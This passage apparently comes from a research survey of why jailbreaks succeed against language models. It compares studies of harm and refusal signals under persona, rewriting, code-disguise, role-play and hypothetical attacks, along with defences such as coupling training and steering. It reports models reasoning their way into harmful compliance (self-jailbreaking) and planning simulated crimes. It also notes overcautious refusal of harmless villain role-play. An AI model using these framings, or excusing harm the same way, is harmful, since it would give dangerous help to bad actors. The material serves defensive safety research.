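Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, studied nine attacks on five open models and concluded the opposite, that models still recognize harm under attack. Their evidence was that the main direction in which jailbreak prompts differ from harmless prompts is similar to the main direction in which plain harmful prompts differ from harmless prompts. In their account, a separate "jailbreak concept", associated with words like "sure" and "yes", overrides the model's recognition of harm.

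Comparing the directions of signals ignores their strength. Suppose plain harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by (10, 0) and jailbreak prompts differ from harmless ones by (3, 1), where the first entry represents harm. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though the harm entry is 3 instead of 10. A model could therefore keep a recognizable harm signal that is too weak to cause refusal, and both groups of researchers could be right about what they measured.

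*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that, in models that process images, the activations for successful jailbreaks formed their own region, separate from both refused and harmless inputs. At least in that setting, successful attacks do not simply make a harmful request look like an ordinary one.

### Three attacks with three patterns

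*HARC*, by Chua, Wu and colleagues, measures harmfulness and refusal separately for three attacks. DAN, a persona attack, tells the model to act as a character without restrictions. PAIR, mentioned earlier, rewrites the request. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

The team measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at a template token after it, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The table gives results for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, mainly at layer 27 of 32.

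| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Iterative rewriting | Lower than for harmless prompts | Active | Strong |
| Code disguise | Weak, as for harmless prompts | Weak, as for harmless prompts | Moderate |

The persona attack looks like a transmission or priority failure, since the model represents harm but not refusal. Code disguise looks like a recognition failure, at least until the answer begins. The rewriting attack is harder to classify. Chua and colleagues think its rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. That could explain the negative harm signal, but not why refusal stays active.

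They nevertheless conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Their own result for the rewriting attack shows that this is not always true. One possible explanation is that the model begins to refuse but then complies. He and colleagues found that some attacks lead the model to apologize first and give harmful help a few sentences later, and in their PAIR example the most likely first words were still words of refusal. In such cases, the refusal signal correctly predicts the opening of the answer, and the failure happens afterwards. Another possibility is that activity along the refusal direction is not enough to produce a refusal.

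The pattern for rewritten prompts is less certain in the second model, Qwen2.5 7B. One part of the paper reports moderate to high levels of both signals for these prompts, while another describes the harm signal as negative in both models.

Differences in wording could explain much of the pattern in the harm column. The harmfulness direction comes from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset, which differ in style as well as in harm. Persona prompts usually leave the harmful request in its original words, while rewriting and code attacks replace or disguise them. If the direction mainly tracked AdvBench's phrasing, persona prompts would score high and the other two would score low.

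### Harm signals while the model is answering

Chua and colleagues also looked for both signals in the first 32 tokens of the answer. This required new directions. Because the models normally refuse harmful requests, the team obtained harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. They then averaged the activations over the 32 tokens for each type of answer and computed

$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} \propto \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

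Answers produced by the persona and rewriting attacks scored high on both directions. Answers to the code attack scored lower than these on the harm direction, but higher than harmless answers. The main comparison used the token where each category's signal peaked, so it shows the signals' peak strength rather than their average strength.

The researchers conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt, but too late to change course. If so, a single answer can involve two kinds of failure. The model starts to comply because it has not recognized the harm, then continues after it has. It could still stop at any later word, so the initial mistake does not explain the whole answer.

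However, the signal may reflect the words already written rather than a judgement about them. In the printed example, the harmless answer recommends books on Roman history and the harmful one starts to explain how to make a bomb. A direction computed from such answers could be detecting the topic of bombs, in which case a summary of a news report about a bomb might score just as high.

Another problem is that, at layer 27 in both Llama and Qwen, the average refusal scores higher on the answer's harm direction than the average harmful answer does. This follows from the two formulas because the answer's harm and refusal directions have a positive cosine similarity, published as 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The made-up numbers below show why, using the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a similarity of 0.6.

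| Average activation | Harm score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 |
| Refusal (7, 4) | 7 | 7.4 |

A refusal contains no harmful help, so the harm direction can't be measuring only how harmful the answer is. It may track the dangerous request that prompted the answer, or something like caution. The same arithmetic makes harmful answers score higher than harmless ones on the refusal direction. So part of the refusal signal that "returns" during jailbroken answers may come from how the directions were built.

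*TrajGuard* (2026) detects jailbreaks while the model is answering, using harmful and harmless regions fitted only to prompts. These regions therefore can't encode what harmful answers specifically look like, though an answer's topic could still affect where it falls. A stricter test would compare harmful and harmless answers on the same subject. Experimenters could also give the model the same harmful passage, once as its own answer and once as a quotation from the user, to see whether the signal depends on who is providing the help.

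Models' behaviour offers some evidence without a probe. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) notes that models sometimes add a disclaimer after writing harmful content, and attributes the delay to a preference for fluent, consistent text. A disclaimer shows that information about risk has reached the output, but the model could have learned to add one out of habit on certain topics, since warnings often accompany dangerous subjects in training data.

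The signals do not return in every attack, either. He and colleagues followed their probe score and the two attention heads token by token. In one nested-fiction example, both measures stayed close to what they are for a safe prompt throughout the answer. In another attack, the refusal signal was strong during an opening apology, then faded as the model began to help. Their probe seems to track refusal, so these examples do not rule out a continuing harm signal. They show that the refusal signal can weaken during an answer as well as before it.

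### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues used their findings to design a training method, also called HARC, for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling". The idea is that if harm and refusal always become active together, an attack can't suppress one and leave the other. For a harmful prompt, training tries to reduce

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

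where each *p* is the cosine similarity between the activation and the relevant direction, and *m* is a target of 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *p*<sub>refusal</sub>), which penalizes any positive value. The method applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

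For a harmful prompt with *p*<sub>harm</sub> = 0.6 and *p*<sub>refusal</sub> = −0.1, the harm term of the loss is zero because 0.6 already exceeds the target, and the refusal term is 0.6, so training raises only the refusal signal. The refusal term would still be 0.6 if *p*<sub>harm</sub> were zero. The loss therefore trains the model to activate both signals on the same prompts without requiring refusal to depend on harm, although the two directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers.

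The team tested the trained models on four attacks, none of which was the persona attack from their analysis. GPT-4o graded 100 answers per attack from 1 to 5, and the scores below are the average grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
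| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code disguise | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The averages fell 4.67-fold in Llama and 4.75-fold in Qwen. These averages are reported as attack success rates in the paper, but they are not shares of requests. The score would be 0.25 if every answer received a 2, the grade for a warning or general information. The improvement did not come from refusing everything, since refusals of harmless XSTest questions also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen.

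This is good evidence that the training works against these attacks, but weaker evidence about why the original models failed. The coupling losses produced only part of the improvement. On the three attacks other than nested fiction, ordinary training on refusals, without those losses, reduced Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method reduced it to 0.120. Qwen's average score fell from 0.631 to 0.400 without the losses and to 0.173 with the full method. Ordinary training on refusals therefore achieved about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and half in Qwen.

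The small improvement against code disguise fits the view that this attack causes a recognition failure. Chua and colleagues argue that their method strengthens an existing signal, so it helps little when a prompt activates neither direction. But poor comprehension can't be the whole problem, because the untrained Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.688 on this attack, almost twice as high as the 8B model. The larger model's greater ability seems to have made it more useful to the attacker.

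The rewriting attack complicates the argument for coupling. Its prompts had a negative harm signal in the original Llama, yet training reduced the attack's score by almost 90%. The refusal signal was already active for these prompts, and training may simply have made that signal more effective. If so, the result would be weak evidence about whether recognized harm now leads to refusal.

A more direct test would restore one signal at a time during an attack, without further training the model. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) does something similar. Its method breaks activations into many small, interpretable features, then copies individual features from the plain request into the jailbroken version until the model refuses. In a Llama model, this took six changes on average. The method selects changes that bring the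 model's first word closer to what it would have been for the plain request, so it shows which changes are enough to restore refusal, but not that the model had stopped recognizing harm.

### Attack type, token position and layer

Token position accounts for the sharpest apparent conflict, which concerns iterative rewriting. These prompts still looked harmful in the late layers when He and colleagues measured at the last token of the whole prompt, but Chua and colleagues found a negative harm signal at the end of the instruction. Chua and colleagues also found a strong signal just before the answer, but they called it refusal. The two sets of measurements are compatible if the later position mostly carries refusal, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest.

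How well a study can separate the two signals depends on the layer where it measures them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28. Ball and colleagues measured in the middle layers of other models, so some of the drop they report in the harmfulness signal could be a drop in the refusal signal. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity between the directions doesn't peak in the middle layers. In Llama, the harmfulness signal for the persona attack stayed positive from layer 12 to layer 28, so choosing a different layer in that range would not have reversed that result.

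Kumar and Ahuja found that the token positions where changes best restored refusal also depended on the layer. In early layers, these were the tokens of the user's request, while in later layers they were almost all punctuation and template tokens. Researchers who read only one position can therefore miss a signal that has moved elsewhere and wrongly conclude that the model no longer recognizes harm.

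The effect also depends on the type of attack. *JailbreakScope* and *HARC* used different methods, but both found that disguising a request as code made it look harmless. The evidence on personas is less settled, since Ball and colleagues found a weaker harm signal for them and Chua and colleagues found a strong one. These results may be compatible, because the directions came from different kinds of data and a signal can fall considerably while remaining well above the level for harmless prompts. Averages for a family of attacks may also hide differences between requests, because the same persona could affect a question about violence and a question about hacking differently.

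## Fictional, role-play and hypothetical framings

Someone who wants shoplifting advice can ask for it as a scene in a novel, a lesson from a master thief, or an answer to a hypothetical question, and may get the same useful information each time. Measurements of the harm signal have not settled why such framings work. Persona attacks left the signal strong in *HARC* but weakened it in Ball and colleagues' tests.

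There are at least three possible explanations when a model gives a harmful answer in a role-play. The model may reclassify its answer as harmless fiction. It may stop avoiding harm during the role-play, while still recognizing that the answer could hurt someone. Or it may act on the character's values, so that a model playing a thief gives tips on stealing because the thief would.

A language model that treats a dangerous answer as fiction has a recognition failure, which the toy model represents as a lower perceived harm, *h*. If the language model suspends harm avoidance, the weight, *w*, falls instead. This is a priority failure, or a transmission failure if the signal never reaches the decision. If it acts on its character's values, the pull to comply, *b*, changes. A villain's values would raise *b* and a saint's would lower it. Complying for this reason is also a priority failure if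 the language model still recognizes the harm.

| Reading | Hero compared with villain | Perceived harm | Telling the model that the answer would work in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassified as fiction | Little difference | Falls | Restores refusal |
| Harm avoidance suspended | Little difference | Stays high | Little effect |
| Character's values | Hero makes harmful answers rarer, villain more common | Stays high | Little effect on a villain |

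### Villains' speeches and working instructions

A fictional setting sometimes makes a request harmless. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a method for generating over-refusal tests, gives the example of asking how to kill a person in a battlefield game. A villain's threats, lies and boasts are usually harmless too, because reading them doesn't give anyone a new ability. Working instructions for causing harm are still dangerous in a story, because they work just as well after someone copies them out.

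A simple test is to remove the story and ask whether what remains would help someone cause harm. For example, a fictional thief's explanation of how to defeat a shop's security tags would still be useful to a real thief, unlike his boast about emptying the shop. Chowdhury and colleagues graded answers in their role-play study on this principle, counting a simulation or third-person report as harmful if it contained concrete help.

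Models can play fictional villains poorly even when the role-play is harmless. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. A grading model deducted points for anything out of character. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

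The models lost the most points on traits such as manipulativeness and deceit. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming rulers and wrote a shouting match full of insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point out that Claude models ranked near the top for general conversation but between 10th and 16th for playing villains. The gap is suggestive, but they did not compare any model before and after safety training, and subtle deceit may be harder to write than kindness.

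If this explanation is right, safety training has taught models to avoid language that sounds wicked even when it harms nobody, just as some models refuse to kill a Python process. The result is also evidence against the simplest version of the view that a model playing a character takes on the character's values, because a model that fully adopted a manipulator's values should be better at manipulating people in character.

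### The harm signal under professional role-play

Chowdhury and colleagues studied a different kind of role-play, with professional characters such as a threat analyst or a security historian. They placed harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in four such frames and tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also hand-wrote a matching harmless request for each harmful one. Across models and benchmarks, refusal rates for the harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

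For each model, they took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, *r*, and the same difference with role-play, *δ*. They then computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

A score of 1 means the difference keeps its full strength along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along that direction. For example, if *r* = (10, 0) and *δ* = (8, 3), the score is 80/100 = 0.8. If role-play shrinks the difference to (1, 2), the score is 0.1.

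The team calls this score "harmfulness retention" when they measure it over the request's tokens and "refusal transfer" when they measure it over the tokens that introduce the reply. The table gives average scores in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B for AdvBench requests that the models refused without role-play.

| Effect of role-play | Score at the request | Score just before the answer |
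|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The scores at the request are almost the same in both rows, so a weaker harm signal there does not explain why some attacks worked and others failed. Some frames had as few as two retained refusals, but the gap in the later score remained when the team used only frames with at least 20.

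The score at the request is high partly because instructions placed after it cannot change the activations there. The persona and most of the scenario come before the request, so they could have weakened the signal there, but they mostly did not.

The low score just before the answer is harder to interpret because it fits both priority failure and transmission failure. Without role-play, the models were about to refuse the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones, so *r* at this position includes the difference between refusing and answering. When role-play makes a model answer both kinds of request, that difference should disappear, whichever failure is the cause.

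The Llama and Qwen comparisons are also flawed because the plain requests came with a short system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while the role-play prompts had none. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so neither of its conditions had one, and it showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 just before the answer.

A separate experiment kept the system message constant while adding parts of the frame one at a time. The figures are averages over the same three models.

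| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Task and format instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona did little by itself, and most of the effect appeared without one. These professionals are also not wicked, so the idea that the model adopts its character's values explains little here. Combining a scenario with detailed instructions had a large effect, which seems to come more from a strong tendency to complete tasks.

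Reclassification is still possible in a modified form. Security work routinely includes reports on how criminals operate, so a model could recognize that a request concerns something dangerous and still classify its answer as a legitimate report. A strong harm signal measured at the request would not rule this out, because it does not show how the model classifies the answer.

### Restoring refusal inside the model

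Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to repair the models' behaviour by adding the missing difference, *r* − *δ*, to the activations just before the answer. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request for which an attack had succeeded. In Qwen3 14B, the repair raised refusals of AdvBench requests by 100 percentage points in one frame and by 0.2 in another. The team built and tested each repair on the same requests, so the best figures probably overstate how well the repairs would work on new requests.

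They tested a related edit on separate requests, moving the activations towards their average value in prompts without the scenario. With no persona present, this reduced harmful answers by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. But scenario edits raised refusals of the harmless partner requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edits must therefore have worked partly by making the models more inclined to refuse any request, so the reduction in harmful answers is weak evidence that information about harm had failed to reach the decision.

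Putting a harmless request inside a frame sometimes made it harmful. In one set of Llama tests, where the frame was a simulated attack for security training, 31.4% of the answers to harmless requests contained harmful help and only 14.3% were useful. The frame included instructions to give attack procedures, so the model could produce them whatever the request was. Some of the extra refusals may therefore have been appropriate, and matching the requests did not fully isolate the effect of their content.

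In Llama, much of the scenario's effect passed through three attention heads. The researchers tested whether these heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it, which might have revealed how the model classifies its task. Transferring the heads' output between the two kinds of prompt changed the rate of harmful answers. Transferring it between different wordings of the analysis prompt also changed the rate, so the heads may simply respond to wording.

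### Heroes and villains

Comparing characters with different morals tests the character's-values reading more directly. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) took 80 characters, 20 from each of Yi and colleagues' four moral levels. They gave each character five harmful tasks that suited it and had a language model rewrite each task as a scene. The table shows the share of tasks for which the models gave harmful answers.

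| Model | No character | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

All five models gave harmful answers less often when playing a paragon than when playing no character. That is difficult to explain if models treat everything in a story as harmless, or if role-play stops them from avoiding harm, because a story about Superman is as fictional as one about the Joker.

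The tasks do not account for the difference. Without a character, Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 60% of the paragons' tasks and 60% of the villains' tasks. When Qin and colleagues swapped the two sets in a separate test, paragons still gave harmful answers to only 18% of the tasks, and villains to 59%. The elaborate scenes were not essential either. Just telling Qwen3 32B to play a villain raised its rate of harmful answers by 32 percentage points, and then rewriting the task as a scene lowered it by 4 points.

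Still, harmful answers do not increase steadily as characters become less moral. Llama gave more of them as an egoist than as a villain, and gpt-oss-20b rarely gave any, mostly because it dropped the role. In the other models, harmful answers increased most between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is also where Yi and colleagues found the largest fall in acting quality. The models therefore gave harmful help more readily as characters they portrayed less convincingly. Perhaps they pick up from an egoist's description that he disregards rules, but imitate little else about him. This is only a guess, because the two studies scored different things.

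Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) present evidence from models' activations that the character matters in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded activations while Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played many of 275 roles. They then subtracted the average for those roles from the average for each model's ordinary assistant character, which gave a direction that measures how close the model is to its usual character. Persona jailbreaks drew harmful answers in 65.3–88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona.

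Steering the models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers but raised refusals only slightly. The models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses that harm the environment, but after steering it suggested boycotting them and reporting them to regulators. These answers are quite unlike the blanket refusals in the previous experiment, and we would expect them if the model's advice depended on whose values it was acting on. But Lu and colleagues suggest that the assistant end partly encodes harmlessness itself, so the steering might instead have restored a suspended avoidance of harm.

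A further experiment helps to separate these possibilities. The team gave Qwen3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The roles of angel and demon moved the model about equally far from its usual assistant character, but the demon led to more harmful answers. The character the model adopts therefore matters, not only its departure from the assistant character.

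### How often the models noticed the harm

Qin and colleagues argue that models playing villains recognize that the request is harmful and comply anyway. They borrow the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people justify harmful acts to themselves while keeping a good opinion of their own character. They report that in 92% of successful attacks with villains, the reasoning trace contained such a justification after the model had identified the harm.

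Their detailed results do not support that figure. A language model graded the traces of four reasoning models playing villains.

| Model | Risk noted | Argument for staying in character | Harm dismissed as fictional | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% | 83.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

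The 92% matches the share of Qwen3 32B's traces that contained a justification, whether or not they also noted the risk. The percentages seem to cover all the villain cases rather than just the successful attacks, since gpt-oss-20b had only about four of those, too few to produce a figure of 92.9%.

Out of every 100 cases, Qwen3 32B noted the risk in 66 and gave a harmful answer in 86, so it noted the risk in 60–77% of the successful attacks. The share is at most 66 out of 86, if it gave a harmful answer every time it noted the risk. It is at least 52 out of 86, if it noted the risk in all 14 cases where it did not give a harmful answer. The same calculation gives 38–74% for Qwen3 8B.

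Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces included the risk in most of the successful attacks, which is good evidence that many of them were not simple misreadings. But in at least 23% of the successful attacks, the trace contained no mention of risk, and some of those could be recognition failures. The team checked the grader against human judgements of harmful answers, acting quality and justifications, but does not report checking it for risk awareness.

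The grader also used "moral justification" loosely. In Bandura's theory, the term means presenting harm as serving a higher moral purpose. The grader counted any trace in which the model argued that it had to comply to stay true to the character's traits or goals. A model may argue this only because the prompt told it to play a villain, which would be closer to following an instruction than to excusing a wrong. Either way, when the model had noted both the role and the risk, it gave more weight to the role.

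The models rarely dismissed harm as fictional, which is evidence against the reclassification reading, at least as a step in their stated reasoning. A model that assumed the whole scene was fiction might have had no reason to say so.

Qin and colleagues used these findings to design a defence called MD-Shield. They trained Qwen3 8B on some harmless role-play and 180 examples of refusals. In each refusal, the model identifies its tendency to comply for the character's sake, checks whether the harm would be real, rejects the justification and refuses in character. For example, a thief might decline out of professional pride. Harmful answers fell from 25.8% to 8.6% on cases left out of training, and from 7.8% to 4.4% with characters left out of training.

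Checking for real harm could correct a misreading, so the training targets recognition as well as priorities, and it is unclear which problem it fixed. RealSafe-R1, a model trained on general safety reasoning, did better on both tests, at 5.0% and 3.3%, and stayed in character almost as well. But on another role-play benchmark, MD-Shield gave fewer harmful answers (2.3%, against 5.2%) and stayed in character much more consistently. Targeting the excuse may have helped preserve the role more than it helped prevent harm.

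The team also added a short safety reminder at the start of the model's reasoning, and harmful answers on the first test rose from 25.8% to 33.0%. The reminder might have been expected to help if the model had recognized the harm but given it too little weight. It may have been too weak to override the role, or the model may have needed to examine the request more closely.

### Hypothetical questions and stated purposes

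The idea that the model adopts a character's values cannot explain why hypothetical questions weaken refusal, because those questions contain no character. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested framings such as a question about the future or a request for an encyclopedia article. For each framing, the experimenters computed the average change it caused in Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the user's message. They then added that change to the model's activations on 50 plain requests that it firmly refused, which weakened its refusals.

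Rewording can therefore affect refusal without any persona. But the average change combines all the framing's effects, including any fall in perceived harm, so the experiment does not show whether the model has reclassified the request or stopped being cautious about it.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) made the opposite change, turning requests for help with misconduct into questions about whether the action was acceptable. The refusal rate across eight models rose from 52% to 88%, and the models recognized the misconduct in more than 94% of the rewritten requests. This fits priority failure, because the pressure to complete a task disappears when the user only wants an opinion. The questions are also an easier test, because a model can answer them by saying that fraud is unacceptable. As with Ding and colleagues' tests, a model that recognizes harm when asked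 about it may not recognize it while doing the work.

Stated purposes can have even larger effects. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to produce fallacious arguments about 80 claims. No model refused more than 0.6% of the time when the prompt presented the task as coaching. But GPT-5.5 refused almost every request about the same claims when the prompt stated an intention to manipulate people.

The reclassification reading fits this well, since the stated purpose is evidence about how someone will use the answer. Teaching people about bad arguments is reasonable, so complying with a coach is not necessarily a mistake. Compliance is a recognition failure if the stated purpose is false and the model believes it, though the text may give the model no way to check.

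Telling a model that it is in a simulation is another kind of hypothetical framing. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told eight models this and assigned them crimes such as robbery and kidnapping in invented places. All eight planned and carried out the crimes. They used more force or destruction than the task required in 13.9% of runs, ranging from 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1. A plan to rob an imaginary vault helps a real robber much less than working instructions would, so treating the task as fiction was at least partly correct.

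Afterwards, the researchers showed each model a log of its actions and asked what it had done. In some versions, they added that a user had carried out the plan in reality. Six of the models acknowledged their actions in 88–100% of runs in every version, and DeepSeek-R1 did so even though it rated the strongest version of the claim credible in 94.5% of runs. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals to answer rose from 4.5% to 73.2% when the prompt combined that claim with a warning about responsibility.

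The questions covered only the log's contents, so the answers do not show whether models that believed the crimes were real would still have planned them. To test that, researchers would have to give models the same tasks with and without the simulation label, using plans that would work equally well in either case.

Researchers might also be able to detect reclassification in a model's internal representations. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that language models represent the difference between real life and fantasy better than earlier research had implied. An experimenter could check whether a successful framing shifts the model's representation of working instructions toward fantasy, then reverse only that shift. If the model then refused, reclassification would be a likely cause of its earlier compliance. If it still complied, it would more likely have suspended its caution or adopted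 the character's values.

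## Reasoning that names the harm and then complies

In a role-play attack, the user supplies a story that makes a harmful answer seem acceptable. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes invent such a story themselves. These written traces seem to be the most direct evidence of whether a model noticed the harm, and in many of them the model mentions the harm shortly before it complies.

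### Excuses after harmless training

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open reasoning models made by further training ordinary chat models on mathematics, science or code. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions gave harmful answers to 60–95%. An answer counted as harmful even if it contained only one useful detail.

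In 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the trace contained at least one sentence that argued for complying despite the harm. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. For example, a model might assume that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional, though nothing in the request suggested it. These excuses did not come directly from the training data. Yong and Bach found none of the most frequent phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the 1,000 examples used to train one group of models.

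In one trace, the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B responds to a request for help creating a website that promotes white supremacy and glorifies hate crimes. It first plans the site as if this were an ordinary task. It then notes that promoting hate is illegal in many places and immediately suggests a mock website for educational purposes. It objects to this suggestion because the wording implies a real site, but soon supposes that the user is curious or writing a story. After a reminder to act responsibly, it raises the possibility of a student researching extremism, and then of a satirist. The final answer calls such a website illegal and unethical, then gives steps for building a "mock" one, which would presumably also work for a real one.

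The models noted the harm in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases. When Yong and Bach asked them separately whether each request was safe, the models correctly classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. Both figures probably overstate how well the models recognized harm. GPT-5, which identified the excuses, had instructions to count a sentence only if the model clearly understood that the request was harmful, so the 85% figure partly follows from the definition. The classification test used only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Still, s1.1-7B raised the legal problem without being asked, which is hard to explain if it had misread the request.

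### Perceived harm during the trace

Yong and Bach also looked for changes inside s1.1-7B as it reasoned. To find a direction for perceived harm, they told the original chat model to classify every request as harmful, then every request as harmless, and compared the activations. They found a compliance direction similarly, by telling the model to always help or always decline. The two directions were nearly perpendicular.

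Across 102 hand-checked cases, an excuse lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9 on average and raised the compliance score by 3.1. For comparison, the experimenters went back to where the excuse began and had the model generate new sentences until one was not an excuse. These replacements barely changed either score. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, the excuse must have caused the shift.

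It is less clear what the shift means. Like the harm signals measured in answers, the score may partly reflect the words the model has just written. Its level before the reasoning began also depended on the method, with harmful requests looking safe on a direction computed from the model's answers but clearly unsafe on one computed from the prompts. The drop after certain excuses appeared with both methods, so there is better evidence that perceived harm falls than that it falls low enough for the model to consider the request harmless. Weng and colleagues also found that harmfulness stayed readable throughout reasoning traces, which is another reason to doubt that the signal disappears.

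When Yong and Bach added the perceived-harm direction after an excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger steering increased refusals further. In the website example, they set the strength at each layer according to how far the perceived-harm score had fallen there. The model then reasoned that the user might be planning something illegal, and declined. Steering against the compliance direction also restored refusals, so these experiments do not show whether the fall in perceived harm or the rise along the compliance direction had caused the harmful answer.

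Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original chat model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to its 1,000 science and mathematics examples. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and from 90.7% to 19.7% on a separate set of jailbreaks, with no loss of reasoning ability. Fifty examples are probably too few to teach a model what harm is, so the training more likely changed how the model used what it had already learned.

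About 37% of the repaired model's safe answers still followed a reasoning trace that contained an excuse. In one trace, the model considered that someone asking for a computer virus might be curious or a student, but it refused anyway. So an excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. The model must also be inclined enough to comply, and the repaired model's compliance score was lower before it started to reason.

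### Harm missed and harm overridden

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models miss the harm in a request and how often they notice it but answer anyway. They used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes many jailbreaks. They divided each reasoning trace into three parts, which identify risks, analyse them and plan the answer. One language model judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the first part of the trace had identified a risk.

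Nearly 80% of Qwen3 32B's harmful answers, and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's, came after the model had identified a risk in its reasoning trace. Mao and colleagues sorted these cases by what the model did next and found similar results for all five models they analysed.

| Type | What the model does after noting the risk | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Answers and adds a disclaimer | 57–59% |
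| Benign reframing | Decides that the user's purpose is harmless | 37–41% |
| Faulty logic | Reasons wrongly from complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt | 2–5% |

Mao and colleagues also count answers that merely add a warning, which makes these shares look much higher than Yong and Bach's 20–60%. Benign reframing and faulty logic alone account for about 33% of Qwen3 32B's harmful answers (0.80 × 41%) and 40% of DeepSeek-R1's (0.937 × 43%). Both figures fall within Yong and Bach's range, though the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

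The automated classifications of these cases correlated with those of two human experts at 0.83 and 0.85. Most disagreements were between reframing and faulty logic, so the large share of warnings is probably reliable. However, mentions of risk, like disclaimers, may be habitual on certain topics, and a judge would still count them.

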